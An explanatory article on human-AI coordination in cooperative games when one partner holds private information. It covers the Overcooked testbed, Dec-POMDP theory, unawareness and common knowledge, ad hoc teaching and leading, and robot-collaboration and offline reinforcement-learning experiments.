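# Human-AI coordination in cooperative games when one partner knows more than the other

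## What does it mean for one partner in a cooperative game to know more?

In a cooperative game, all players receive the same score, so no player can gain at another's expense. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also call these common-payoff games, or games of pure common interest, and use them to study how well an AI system works alongside a person. The games can still be hard because players must coordinate their actions, often while knowing different things. Private information is anything relevant to the score that one player knows and the other does not. The player who has it is the informed partner, and the other is the uninformed partner.

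A wrong guess about the other player does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the human's strongest reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes the human will pick the best branch and expects 8 points for both players. The human picks the other branch, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

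### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of the experiments on this subject use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built for their 2019 study. Two cooks move around a small grid with counters, pots and dispensers. Each cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, which covers picking things up, putting them down and filling a dish. The cooks put three onions in a pot, and the soup takes 20 time steps to cook. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, and both cooks receive 20 points. The team's score is its total after a fixed time, which was 400 steps in the original study.

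The kind of coordination the cooks need depends on the floor plan. In the Cramped Room layout, they mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint plan.

These rules have barely changed since. In the human experiment of *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that learn to coordinate during play, participants controlled a chef with the arrow keys and the space bar, filled the same three-onion pots, and watched a running score on the screen. If one dish were secretly worth double points, a player could discover this by watching the score, and the information would no longer be private.

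### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, the game moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the actions taken. "Partially observable" means that a player may not see the whole state. "Decentralised" means that each player chooses actions using only their own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a Dec-POMDP for *m* players as follows.

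- *S* is the set of states. A state holds everything that bears on the game at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they carry, how long the soup has cooked.
- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the probability that state s′ follows state s when the players take actions a¹ to aᵐ.
- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the expected reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωⁱ is the set of things player *i* might observe, and O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) is the probability that the players observe o¹ to oᵐ after those actions have led to s′.

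A local policy δⁱ specifies player *i*'s action after each possible history of that player's own observations. A joint policy δ = ⟨δ¹, …, δᵐ⟩ consists of one local policy per player. The problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

This model can represent private information precisely. Suppose the state includes a switch θ, equal to 1 if a bonus applies and 0 if not, and only player 1 observes it. Then δ¹ can depend on θ directly, while δ² can depend on it only through what player 2 does observe, which may include player 1's behaviour. The model does not distinguish between talking and acting. A spoken word, a mark on a blackboard and a cook walking towards the tomatoes are all actions by one player that change what the other observes.

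The original kitchen has no such switch. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that it is fully observable, meaning both cooks see the entire state, so each can compute every optimal joint plan from the current state alone. They can still fail by settling on different plans, but neither knows anything about the kitchen that the other doesn't.

Splitting the information between players makes planning much harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with two or more players, solving a Dec-POMDP over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, a class that includes problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The same problem with a single player is PSPACE-complete, which is probably far easier. Their proof helps explain why. It can be pictured as a game in which a referee privately shows each of two players a square on a huge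 grid, asks for a tile to put there, and checks whether the two answers could belong to one valid tiling. Since neither player knows which square the other saw, they can be sure of passing only if they agree in advance on policies that give compatible tiles for every pair of squares the referee might choose.

### What one partner can know alone

The private knowledge may be a fact about the world. Gessler and colleagues put a recipe indicator in their game's kitchen and limit how far each cook can see, so one cook may know the current order while the other has to guess. A partner who lacks this kind of fact could, in principle, find it out by going to look.

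The extra knowledge may instead be a scoring rule, such as a hidden bonus that raises the team's reward for certain actions and that only one player knows about. The bonus changes the reward R but nothing that a cook can see in the kitchen. An uninformed partner can learn about it from the score, by being told, or by working out why the other cook keeps making what seems to be the wrong soup.

A partner can also know more about their own goals, which may not be written in any rule. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a human who dislikes onions and so collects only tomatoes, in a kitchen that accepts both. The human is the informed partner because they know their own preference. The AI has trained with a pool of simulated partners who all played for the highest official score. It ignores the human's tomatoes and adds onions,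 and the mixed soups are worth nothing.

Finally, a player knows their own plans and abilities better than anyone else does. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen where the best move is for the human to put an onion in a half-full pot while the AI delivers the finished soup. However, the human is standing close to the dishes and is visibly about to deliver the soup. An AI that assumes the human plays optimally expects them to turn round, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser and the two end up doing the same job. In a Dec-POMDP, an intention like this is part of the player's policy δⁱ rather than the state. Bernstein and colleagues' theory assumes that a single planner chooses all the policies together, so every player's plan is known in advance. That assumption doesn't hold when a player's partner is a stranger.

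### What the knowledge is worth

An invented example shows what private information can and cannot do for a team. Two cooks each choose an ingredient at the same time, without talking. They score 0 if they choose differently and 20 if both choose onion. If both choose tomato, they score 40 when a bonus is on and 10 when it is off. The bonus is on with probability 0.3.

| Who knows whether the bonus is on | Best joint policy | Average score |
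|---|---|---|
| Neither cook | Always onion | 20 |
| Both cooks, and each knows that the other does | Tomato if on, onion if off | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26 |
| One cook, who cannot pass it on | Always onion | 20 |

An uninformed pair prefers onion because tomato averages only 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19. Full knowledge adds 6 points a round. In the last row, only one cook is informed. Even when that cook is certain that tomato would score 40 if both chose it, the other cook will choose onion, and tomato against onion scores 0. The informed cook therefore chooses onion too, and the knowledge adds no points unless the partner also has it.

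The informed partner's knowledge can reach the other partner without verbal communication. If the informed cook chooses first and in plain view, the other cook only has to copy the choice for the pair to earn 26. Copying is the simplest case of a best response, the action that scores highest given what the other player is expected to do.

### Knowing that something is missing

The uninformed cook in the example knows that there is a bonus, how likely it is to be on, and what would follow if it were. Many real partners know less. An unaware partner is an uninformed partner who does not know that there is something to find out.

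*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes being unaware as lacking the conception of a possibility, meaning that the person has never thought of it. This differs from lacking information, where the person does not know which of several possibilities holds. In the kitchen, an unaware cook believes that tomato soup pays 10 and has never considered that it might pay anything else.

Both kinds of partner initially prefer onions, so they behave identically until they see the informed cook pick a tomato. A partner who knows that a bonus might exist infers that it is active, because a sensible cook would not otherwise choose a tomato. A partner who is unaware of the possibility can't make this inference. They may still copy the choice, because 10 points beat 0, but they will attribute the tomato to a mistake or an unusual preference and return to onions in the next round.

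Ordinary models of knowledge cannot represent this second partner. In these models, a list of possible states covers everything that might be the case, and a person "knows" whatever is true in every state they consider possible. Schipper presents a short proof by Dekel and colleagues that rests on four mild assumptions. First, a person who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it. Second, nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event. Third, a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. Fourth, everybody knows whatever holds in every state. Suppose a cook is unaware of the bonus. By the third assumption, the cook is also unaware of this unawareness, so by the first, the cook does not know that they do not know of it. But by the second, "the cook does not know of this unawareness" holds in every state,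 so by the fourth, the cook does know that they do not know of it. This is a contradiction, so no one in such a model is ever unaware of anything.

Game theory has the same limitation, which Halpern and Rêgo (2007) address in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. In their opening example, player A can stop the game, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to player B. B has a reply that would make passing the better choice for A, but A is not aware of it. The only reply A knows of leaves A with 0, so a rational A stops. Halpern and Rêgo therefore replace the single game with a collection consisting of the game as an outside observer would describe it and every version that some player at some point believes is the real one. A strategy then specifies what a player would do in each version that the player might believe in. They mainly consider hidden moves, but they extend the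 method to players who disagree about payoffs, and this extension applies to a secret scoring rule.

A person may also fall between the two kinds of ignorance, feeling sure that there is something they have not thought of but unable to say what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to the player's picture of the game, with only a guess at where it leads. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022), a later draft, extends the theory to thoughts such as "there might be something that she is aware of and I am not". A person might naturally think this about a capable AI partner, and so treat a tomato soup that would otherwise look like a blunder as a reason to pay attention.

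### Mutual and common knowledge

Even when both partners have a piece of information, they may be unable to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but believes that nobody else does. The fact is mutual knowledge because everyone knows it. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

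Let Kᵢ(A) stand for "player *i* knows A". First-level mutual knowledge, K¹(A), holds when Kᵢ(A) is true for every player *i*. Level *m* holds when every player knows that level *m* − 1 holds. A is common knowledge when every level holds.

The tomato example shows why the higher levels matter. Suppose the bonus is on and each cook has privately read the notice announcing it, but believes the other has not. Each expects the other to choose onion, so both choose onion and score 20 when they could have scored 40. Adding one more level for only one cook does not help. If the first cook learns that the second has read the notice, but the second still believes the first has not, the second will choose onion and the first will have to do the same.

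Full common knowledge may be out of reach. Halpern and Moses showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that practical systems of communicating processors cannot attain it, though they can often attain weaker versions. The weaker versions are usually enough for a kitchen. A cook who knows that the bonus is on, and who thinks the partner will choose tomato with probability *p*, expects 40*p* from tomato and 20(1 − *p*) from onion, so tomato is better when *p* exceeds one third. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that two or three levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge may be enough for people in practice, and that people have shortcuts such as eye contact. It is much less clear whether a person and an AI share any such shortcut.

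### Partners who have never met

Two cooks who practise together can solve the tomato problem with a private code in which a step left means the bonus is on and a step right means it is off. Such a code is a convention, an arbitrary signal or habit that works only if both partners have adopted it. AI agents that train together invent conventions freely. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game *Hanabi* and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a meaning no human would guess.

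Self-play means scoring an agent with the partner it trained with, and cross-play means scoring it with an agent from a separate training run. Suppose a second pair of cooks has settled on the opposite code. Each pair earns 26 in self-play. If the pairs swap partners, each uninformed cook misreads every step and always picks the wrong ingredient. The cross-play score is 0, compared with 20 for two cooks with no information and no code.

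Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they can coordinate when they first meet. The agents cannot rely on arbitrary conventions, but they can use grounded communication, meaning signals whose truth does not depend on prior agreement or the sender's intentions. Gessler and colleagues describe a toy game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses any button she likes. Whichever button she presses, the animal determines whether the lamp that lights up has an odd or even number, so Bob can tell which animal she saw without having met her before.

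Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of building an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met or trained with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind it. The agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand. It cannot rewrite their policies, although its actions may influence theirs. All of them share a common objective, even if some have extra aims that do not conflict with it. Zero-shot coordination is the special case in which all players receive identical rewards. An AI that meets a human in the kitchen for the first time faces both problems. A hidden bonus adds a third, because the AI must then get a message across to the human without an agreed language.

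### Why believe the informed partner?

Suppose now that the cooks can talk, and the informed one says "tomato". The other cook has good reason to believe it because the game is cooperative. If the bonus were off, saying "tomato" would earn the pair 10 points instead of 20, and the speaker would lose as much as the listener. The speaker also has no reason to say "tomato" and then choose something else, because a speaker who is believed does best by choosing tomato too. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that private information is an easy problem to overcome when partners have enough common interest, a way to communicate, and enough common ground to understand the message.

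Suppose the informed cook also earns a private commission of 15 points for every tomato soup served. With the bonus off, tomato is now worth 10 + 15 = 25 to this cook and onion only 20, so the cook says "tomato" whether the bonus is on or off. A partner who trusts the cook follows this advice, and the shared score averages 19, slightly worse than if neither had known anything. A partner who knows about the commission ignores the advice and sticks to onion for 20. Either way, the team loses the 6 points that honest information would have added. A commission below 10 points would have done no harm, because the cook would still have preferred onion with the bonus off. Dafoe and colleagues report more generally that talk requiring no sacrifice from the speaker works better the more closely the players' preferences agree. When preferences diverge too far, the informed player may need a costly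 signal, an action too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade in a gruelling course.

The listener's belief matters here as much as the speaker's motive. If the listener suspects a commission that does not exist, the listener still chooses onion. Two players can have identical interests and lose the benefit because one of them is unsure that they do. A person who meets an unfamiliar AI has little evidence for judging whose score it is trying to raise.

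## When should the better-informed partner teach instead of simply acting?

An informed partner who cannot speak can teach through its moves, but those moves may lose points. In the tomato example, the cook who knows that the bonus is on can pick tomato while the other cook is still picking onion. The pair then scores 0 in that round instead of 20. If the other cook copies the choice, the pair scores 40 in each later round, so it breaks even in the second round and gains from the third. With only one round left, picking tomato would lose the pair 20 points.

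In *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) work out when such a sacrifice is worthwhile. Their agent has full information about the task, and its one teammate has less. The two share every reward, have never trained together and cannot talk, but the agent knows exactly how its teammate chooses actions. The paper motivates this assumption with the example of an old rover on Mars that nobody can reprogram but whose rules are on record. A new rover arrives with better information and can influence the old one only through its own movements.

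### Leading a teammate one move at a time

Suppose the rovers simultaneously choose where to explore in each of several rounds. Each has three options, and the table gives the payoff that both receive.

| | Old rover: b0 | Old rover: b1 | Old rover: b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New rover: a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **New rover: a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **New rover: a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The old rover expects the new rover to repeat its last move and plays its best response, which is b0 to a0, b1 to a1 and b2 to a2. If the pair starts at a0 and b0, the old rover will keep playing b0 for as long as the new one plays a0, earning 25 a round when 40 is available.

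The new rover could jump straight to a2. The old rover is still playing b0, so the pair earns 0 that round, but the old rover then switches to b2 and the pair earns 40 per round from then on. The new rover could instead play a1 first, which earns 10 against b0 and leads the old rover to switch to b1. Moving to a2 then earns 33, and the old rover follows to b2. Stone and colleagues compare the two paths by adding up how far each round's payoff falls short of 40.

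| Path | Payoffs | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jump | 25, 0, 40, 40, … | 15 + 40 = 55 |
| Gradual | 25, 10, 33, 40, … | 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 |

The gradual path takes a round longer but loses fewer points, because it never passes through the cell worth 0. After three rounds, a pair on the gradual path has earned 68 points, compared with 75 for a pair that stays at a0 and b0. After four rounds, the pair on the gradual path is ahead, 108 to 100.

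Stone and colleagues find the cheapest path by dynamic programming, which solves the short versions of a problem first and builds the longer ones from them. Let Cₙ(aᵢ, bⱼ) be the smallest possible shortfall from that cell onwards if the pair reaches the best cell within *n* moves. For any cell other than the best one,

Cₙ(aᵢ, bⱼ) = (40 − payoff at aᵢ, bⱼ) + the smallest Cₙ₋₁(aₖ, b′) over all aₖ,

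where b′ is the old rover's best response to aᵢ. The calculation for this table runs as follows.

- With *n* = 0, the shortfall is 0 at (a2, b2) and infinite everywhere else.
- With *n* = 1, it is 7 at (a2, b1) and 40 at (a2, b0), because a2 brings the old rover to b2 on the next move.
- With *n* = 2, it is 30 + 7 = 37 at (a1, b0), and 15 + 40 = 55 at the starting cell, which is the direct jump.
- With *n* = 3, the starting cell improves to 15 + 37 = 52, which is the gradual path.

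The number of passes never needs to exceed the number of actions available to the player with fewer. An optimal path never uses the same row twice, because the old rover would give the same reply both times and the new rover could skip the moves in between. A similar argument applies to columns. The total computation grows with the cube of the number of actions.

Gradual paths are rare in small games and common in larger ones. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff tables of each size. A detour beat the direct jump from at least one starting point in only 44 of the 3-by-3 tables, but in 928 of the 10-by-10 tables.

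### Longer memories and random moves

A teammate may respond to more than the last move. Stone and colleagues also consider one that treats the last few moves as frequencies, so that two a0s and one a2 mean a two-thirds chance of a0 next time. If the old rover remembers three moves, a single a2 is not enough to shift it from b0. The new rover has to play a2 twice for nothing, and the direct jump costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual path, it plays a1 twice against b0 and then a2 three times against b1, for a total of 15 + 60 + 21 = 96. The jump is now the better choice by one point. (The article prints 106 for the gradual path because it counts the first loss as 25 rather than 15. Its conclusion still holds.)

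Reaching the best cell may also not be enough, because the teammate may still remember older moves that make another action look better on the next turn. The informed partner therefore has to create a history of moves that keeps the teammate in that cell.

Planning is much harder when the teammate has a longer memory, because the algorithm has to track every possible recent history. Stone and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Within 30 seconds on a laptop of the time, their program could handle a 60-by-60 table if the teammate remembered one move, but only a 4-by-4 table if the teammate remembered five.

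A teammate who sometimes acts at random requires a different adjustment. If it picks a random action with probability ε, the informed partner can't count on reaching a particular cell and has to consider the whole row. For example, suppose one row yields 40 in a single column and 0 in the other two, while another yields 30 in all three. The first row's average payoff is 40(1 − ε) + 40ε/3, which drops below 30 once ε exceeds 0.375, so above that level the informed partner does better by leading the teammate to the second row.

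Leading can fail when the partner doesn't know about a bonus. The old rover starts in the wrong place, but it replies correctly to each move because it uses the true payoff table. A partner unaware of the bonus would use the wrong table. Suppose the 40 in the corner includes a bonus and the old rover believes that cell is worth 20. Its best response to a2 is then b1, which gives 33, and it has no reason to try b2. Playing a2 forever won't get the pair past 33, so to reach 40 the new rover has to change what its teammate believes about the payoffs.

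### Teaching by demonstration

The second half of the article deals with a teammate who does not know the payoffs and has to learn them from results. It adapts the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Here two players take turns, and their payouts go into one total. The teacher knows the average payout of all three arms, but the learner does not. Only the teacher can pull the best arm, which has mean μ\*. The learner can pull the other two, which have means μ₁ and μ₂, where μ\* > μ₁ > μ₂.

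The learner first tries any of its arms that nobody has pulled, then pulls whichever has the better observed average. Both players see the result of every pull, so a demonstration by the teacher counts towards the learner's averages. Without this shared view of the results, as in a game that shows the score only at the end, the learner would learn nothing about payoffs from a demonstration.

In each round, the teacher can pull the best arm, or pull the learner's better arm to try to change the learner's mind. Suppose one round is left, and the mean payouts are 10 for the best arm, 9 for the learner's better arm and 5 for its worse arm. The learner has seen its better arm pay 6 once and its worse arm pay 7 once, so it is about to choose the worse one. If the teacher pulls the better arm and it pays more than 8, that arm's average will rise above 7. Assume the chance of such a payout is 0.6.

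- If the teacher simply acts, the pair expects 10 + 5 = 15.
- If the teacher demonstrates, the pair expects 9 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 16.4.

Now suppose the middle arm has a mean of 7, with the same 0.6 chance of success. Demonstrating gives 7 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 13.2, while acting still gives 15. The lesson has become more expensive, because the teacher gives up 3 points instead of 1. It is also worth less, since a learner who gets the message gains 2 points instead of 4. In general, with one round left and a chance *q* that the demonstration changes the learner's choice, teaching pays when

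μ\* − μ₁ < *q*(μ₁ − μ₂).

With means of 10, 9 and 5, a success chance of just over a quarter is enough.

Stone and colleagues prove that pulling the worst arm to show the learner how bad it is is never the teacher's best choice, however many rounds remain. In the last round, a teacher who pulls the worst arm can expect at most μ₂ + μ₁, while one who pulls the best arm can expect at least μ\* + μ₂, which is more. For longer games, they compare any plan that opens with the worst arm to a rival plan in which the teacher keeps pulling the best arm while the learner makes its own mistakes. If the learner's pulls eventually produce the results that the original plan relied on, the teacher follows the original plan from there, having already made extra pulls of the best arm. If they never do, the rival plan still has more pulls of the best arm and fewer of the worst.

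Two further results limit when the teacher should teach in this three-arm game. It should not demonstrate the arm the learner is about to choose anyway. It also should not teach while either of the learner's arms is untried, because the learner will try that arm without help.

Teaching often becomes more worthwhile as more rounds remain, because the learner has more time to use the lesson, but this is not always so. In one of the article's examples, the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, and otherwise 0. The learner has seen one success in three pulls of its better arm and two in five pulls of the worse one. The teacher should teach with two rounds left, and with five up to at least sixteen, but not with one, three or four. Teaching can be unnecessary because a learner who is about to try the bad arm may find out for itself how bad it is, and the teacher can earn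 full points in the meantime.

In a similar game with 15 rounds to go, acting was the right choice in 80,300 of the 81,600 situations the algorithm examined. Many of those situations would rarely come up in play, so the proportion does not measure how often a good teacher would teach. Stone and colleagues also tried three rules of thumb for payouts that follow a bell curve: never teach, teach whenever the learner favours the wrong arm, and teach whenever teaching would be right in a final round. Each did best under some conditions.

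When the learner has more arms, teaching can also prevent a disaster. Suppose its best arm pays 10 or −9, its second arm pays 1 or −1, and its third pays 0 or −1,000,000, all with equal chances. So far the third arm has paid 0, and the second has paid −1. The learner is about to pull the best arm, but one bad result would make it switch to the third. With two rounds left, the teacher should demonstrate the second arm, so that the learner might have a safer arm to switch to.

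### Sending a message instead

A demonstration uses up a turn. If the partners share even a small vocabulary, the informed one can keep pulling the best arm and pay for a message instead. Barrett, Agmon and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating with Unknown Teammates*, add this option. One newcomer joins an existing team whose members all choose arms at the same time. Before each pull, every agent may broadcast three kinds of message, each at a price:

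- the arm it last pulled and what that arm paid,
- its observed average for an arm and the number of pulls behind it,
- a suggestion to pull a particular arm.

The newcomer can report only results it has seen, so it may still have reason to pull a worse arm in order to report something useful about it.

Barrett and colleagues also drop the assumption that the newcomer knows its teammates' rule. It knows only that they follow one of two types of rule. The first usually pulls the arm with the best average but sometimes picks at random. The second gives extra credit to arms with few pulls. The newcomer doesn't know how random the first is or how much extra credit the second gives, each of which is a number between 0 and 1. It starts with a probability for each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the team. They prove that the newcomer can compute, in polynomial time, a plan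 as close to the best as desired, even if it does not know the arms' payouts in advance.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. In the simplest version, with two arms and known teammates, the bound on the number of states is 6*n*⁴*R*¹³ for *n* teammates and *R* rounds. For seven teammates and ten rounds, the standard size in the experiments, the bound is more than 10¹⁷. The experiments therefore used an approximate planner that simulates many possible futures. It scored better than a newcomer who always pulled the best arm and sent no messages, and better than one who pulled the best arm and broadcast every result. As the penalty for sending a message increased, the planner's advantage shrank, and when the penalty was high enough, the planner stopped sending messages.

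Barrett and colleagues also tested teams that students had written for a course assignment without ad hoc teamwork in mind. At first, the newcomer's behaviour made little difference because these teams quickly found the best arm by themselves. The researchers then rigged the first five rounds so that the best arm rewarded the teammates less often than it should. Planned communication now helped, even though the newcomer's model of its teammates was wrong. Sharing private knowledge was worth giving up some reward when the teammates had drawn a false conclusion that they were unlikely to correct on their own.

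### Are people fixed and known?

Stone and colleagues assume that the agent's teammate follows one rule, which the agent knows in advance, but a human partner's rule is unknown and may change during the game. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises a series of experiments in which the robot estimates the person's inner state and how it changes as the person adapts to the robot. Three of these experiments show how far human partners depart from the assumption of a fixed, known rule.

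In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Each person said which bottle they wanted first, and the experimenters then made the other one the better choice. Only the robot had this information. For each person, the robot estimates α, the probability that they switch to its goal after noticing that it disagrees with them. It raises the estimate when the person gives way and lowers it when they insist. If the estimate is high, the robot holds out for the better bottle. Otherwise, it goes along with the person.

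Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, 12 took the better bottle in at least one of three trials, nine of them in the last, and four never did. When the robot simply followed the person's preference, only two of 17 changed goals. People evidently respond to being led, but a robot that assumed a single known α would misjudge many of them. The assumption of a short memory held up better. Most people who switched were reacting to the robot's previous action, so the model needed only a one-step memory.

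The closest human counterpart to the teaching problem is *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017). The robot knows the full payoff table, while the human starts with a mistaken version and chooses the best response according to it. The model therefore covers the case of a hidden bonus, which the theory of leading does not. The two clear a table together for three rounds, scoring a point for each object that ends up in a bin. The human does not know that the robot cannot lift the far bottle while it is full of water, or that the robot may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the near one.

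| Robot's action | Human only clears cups | Human also moves the bin | Human also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches for the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches for both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, a person who sees an action go wrong learns the right response to it with probability 0.9. A robot that reaches for both bottles every time therefore has an expected reward of 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Doing nothing would earn 6 over the three rounds, so the robot does best to fail on purpose in the first.

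The experiment compared this robot with one that expected any failure to teach the person the whole table. To teach at a smaller loss, the second robot reached for the near bottle first, lost only the bin, and then went for both. But watching the bin fall taught people about the bin, and six of the ten people in one such group did not empty the bottle in the next round. Across 60 participants, the robot that taught the specific lesson earned 42% more than the other when it had to infer whether the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenters told it.

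People learned more slowly than the model assumed. After one failed attempt at both bottles, 73% gave the right reply, compared with the predicted 90%, though everyone had learned it by the third round. Three of eleven did the right thing in the first round, emptying the bottle before any failure, but they said they did it because they had time, a reason the model doesn't include. The participants were people on a university campus who received an explanation of the robot's error message, and the experimenters expect the learning rate to depend on the task and the population.

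Unlike Barrett and colleagues' agents, people may not believe the messages they receive. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), 151 people did an online task in which they and a robot carried a table through a door. The instructions nudged them towards the worse of two ways to turn it. When the robot could only push the other way, 60% switched to the better one. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, which was not significantly higher. When it could tell people which way to turn the table, everyone switched.

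The robot's claim to know best was true, but several people doubted it, and one commented that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the experimenters dropped "I think" to make the robot more assertive, and 90% adapted, again without a significant difference. People had no way to check the claim, while an instruction at least told them what to do next. However, people's willingness to follow instructions would be a concern if the robot were wrong about the better way.

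### Teammates who change

The general definition of ad hoc teamwork never required a known teammate. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), for example, the agent may start with an incomplete description of its teammates. To make the mathematics manageable, Stone and colleagues assumed that teammates' behaviour was fixed and known, and later theory has gradually dropped these assumptions. *Shapley Machine* (2025) traces the progression from models in which the agent knows its teammates' policies, to models in which it must infer them, and then to models in which teammates change their policies during a task.

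Recent methods put some of this into practice. An agent trained to maximise one average score tends to settle on a single way of cooperating, which fails with a partner who prefers another. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and so can keep several ways of cooperating available. The agent uses predictions about its teammates to choose among these. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) combines commonsense rules with models of each teammate, which the agent learns from little data and revises when they no longer fit the teammate's behaviour. Its tests involve a human and up to three such agents doing household tasks in a simulator.

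*RecBayes* (2025) also drops the assumption that the agent has a complete view of the task. Its agent never needs to see the full state of the environment or its teammates' actions, even in training. It uses its own partial observations to work out which of several familiar teams and tasks it is facing. This brings the theory closer to games in which each partner knows something different.

Teammates who learn are the central case for an informed partner, because teaching can't help a teammate who is unable to learn. The general definition allows such teammates, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that the teammates in most studies are simple hand-written rules or trained policies that no longer change. Most studies also assume that all teammates share a single reward, whereas this paper gives them partly different goals. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*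 (2025) lists cooperation with learning teammates among the main open problems.

Most of these advances help an agent learn what its teammate is like and adapt. They help less with the question Stone and colleagues asked, which is when to give up points so that the teammate learns something. Language models can explain what they know in ordinary sentences, which might make that question obsolete. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) treats this as an open empirical question and tests whether such models can work together in free conversation with no agreed protocol.

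*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The experiments gave teams of language models problems from human psychology, such as ranking the items most useful for surviving on the Moon, and gave some members expert information. The teams did consistently worse than the best-informed member working alone, even in a condition where the experimenters told the whole team who the expert was. Since talking carried no penalty either, the knowledge was lost between hearing what the informed partner knew and acting on it, a stage that the bandit models leave out.

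## What happened when an AI knew about a bonus and its human partner did not?

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) paired people in the Overcooked kitchen with an AI that knew about a bonus hidden from them. The AI could not talk, so it could earn the bonus only through its own moves and the human's reactions to them. It had to learn how people react from recordings of other people cooking together, whereas Stone and colleagues' theory of leading assumes that the informed partner already knows how its teammate will react.

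### The hidden rules

Hong and colleagues used a version of the game in which soups can contain tomatoes as well as onions. They tested two extra rules without telling the human player about either. Under the Human Deliver rule, a soup earned 40 points instead of the usual 20 if the human carried it to the serving area. Under the Tomato Bonus rule, a soup earned 40 points if it contained only tomatoes.

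Neither rule requires the human to do anything that looks like a mistake. Someone who believes that every soup is worth 20 has no reason to prefer onions or to care who does the carrying, so the AI only had to influence choices the human was indifferent about. The unaware cook in the invented tomato example was harder to influence, because that cook believed tomato soup was worth 10 and onion soup 20. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a partner who thinks the AI is leading them to a worse result.

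### Learning from other people's games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, usually over a very large number of attempts. Practising on people this way is slow and can be unsafe. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try anything out.

The method first cuts each recorded game into single steps. A step consists of the situation *s*, the action *a* that the player took, the reward *r* that followed, and the next situation *s*′. Hong and colleagues describe each situation with 64 numbers, which include the cook's position relative to the other cook, the nearest plate and the pot.

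The researchers then relabel each delivery in the recordings with the points it would have earned under the rule that the AI will face. The people recorded were not playing for the bonus, so a tomato soup that earned them 20 points goes into the training data as 40.

From these steps, a neural network learns a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training moves each estimate towards

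r + 0.99 × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′.

The factor 0.99 makes a reward count slightly less for each step it is delayed. After training, the AI takes whichever of its six actions has the highest value.

Choosing the highest value is risky when the data are fixed. The network may badly overestimate an action that nobody took in that situation, and the AI can't discover the error by trying it. Hong and colleagues therefore use conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training objective. For each recorded step, the penalty is

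α × [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)],

where α sets its strength. The first term in the brackets is close to the highest value in that situation. Suppose the network gives 30 to the action the player took and 50 to one that nobody tried. The penalty is then about 20α, and training pushes the untested 50 down. If the recorded action already has the highest value by a clear margin, the penalty is almost zero.

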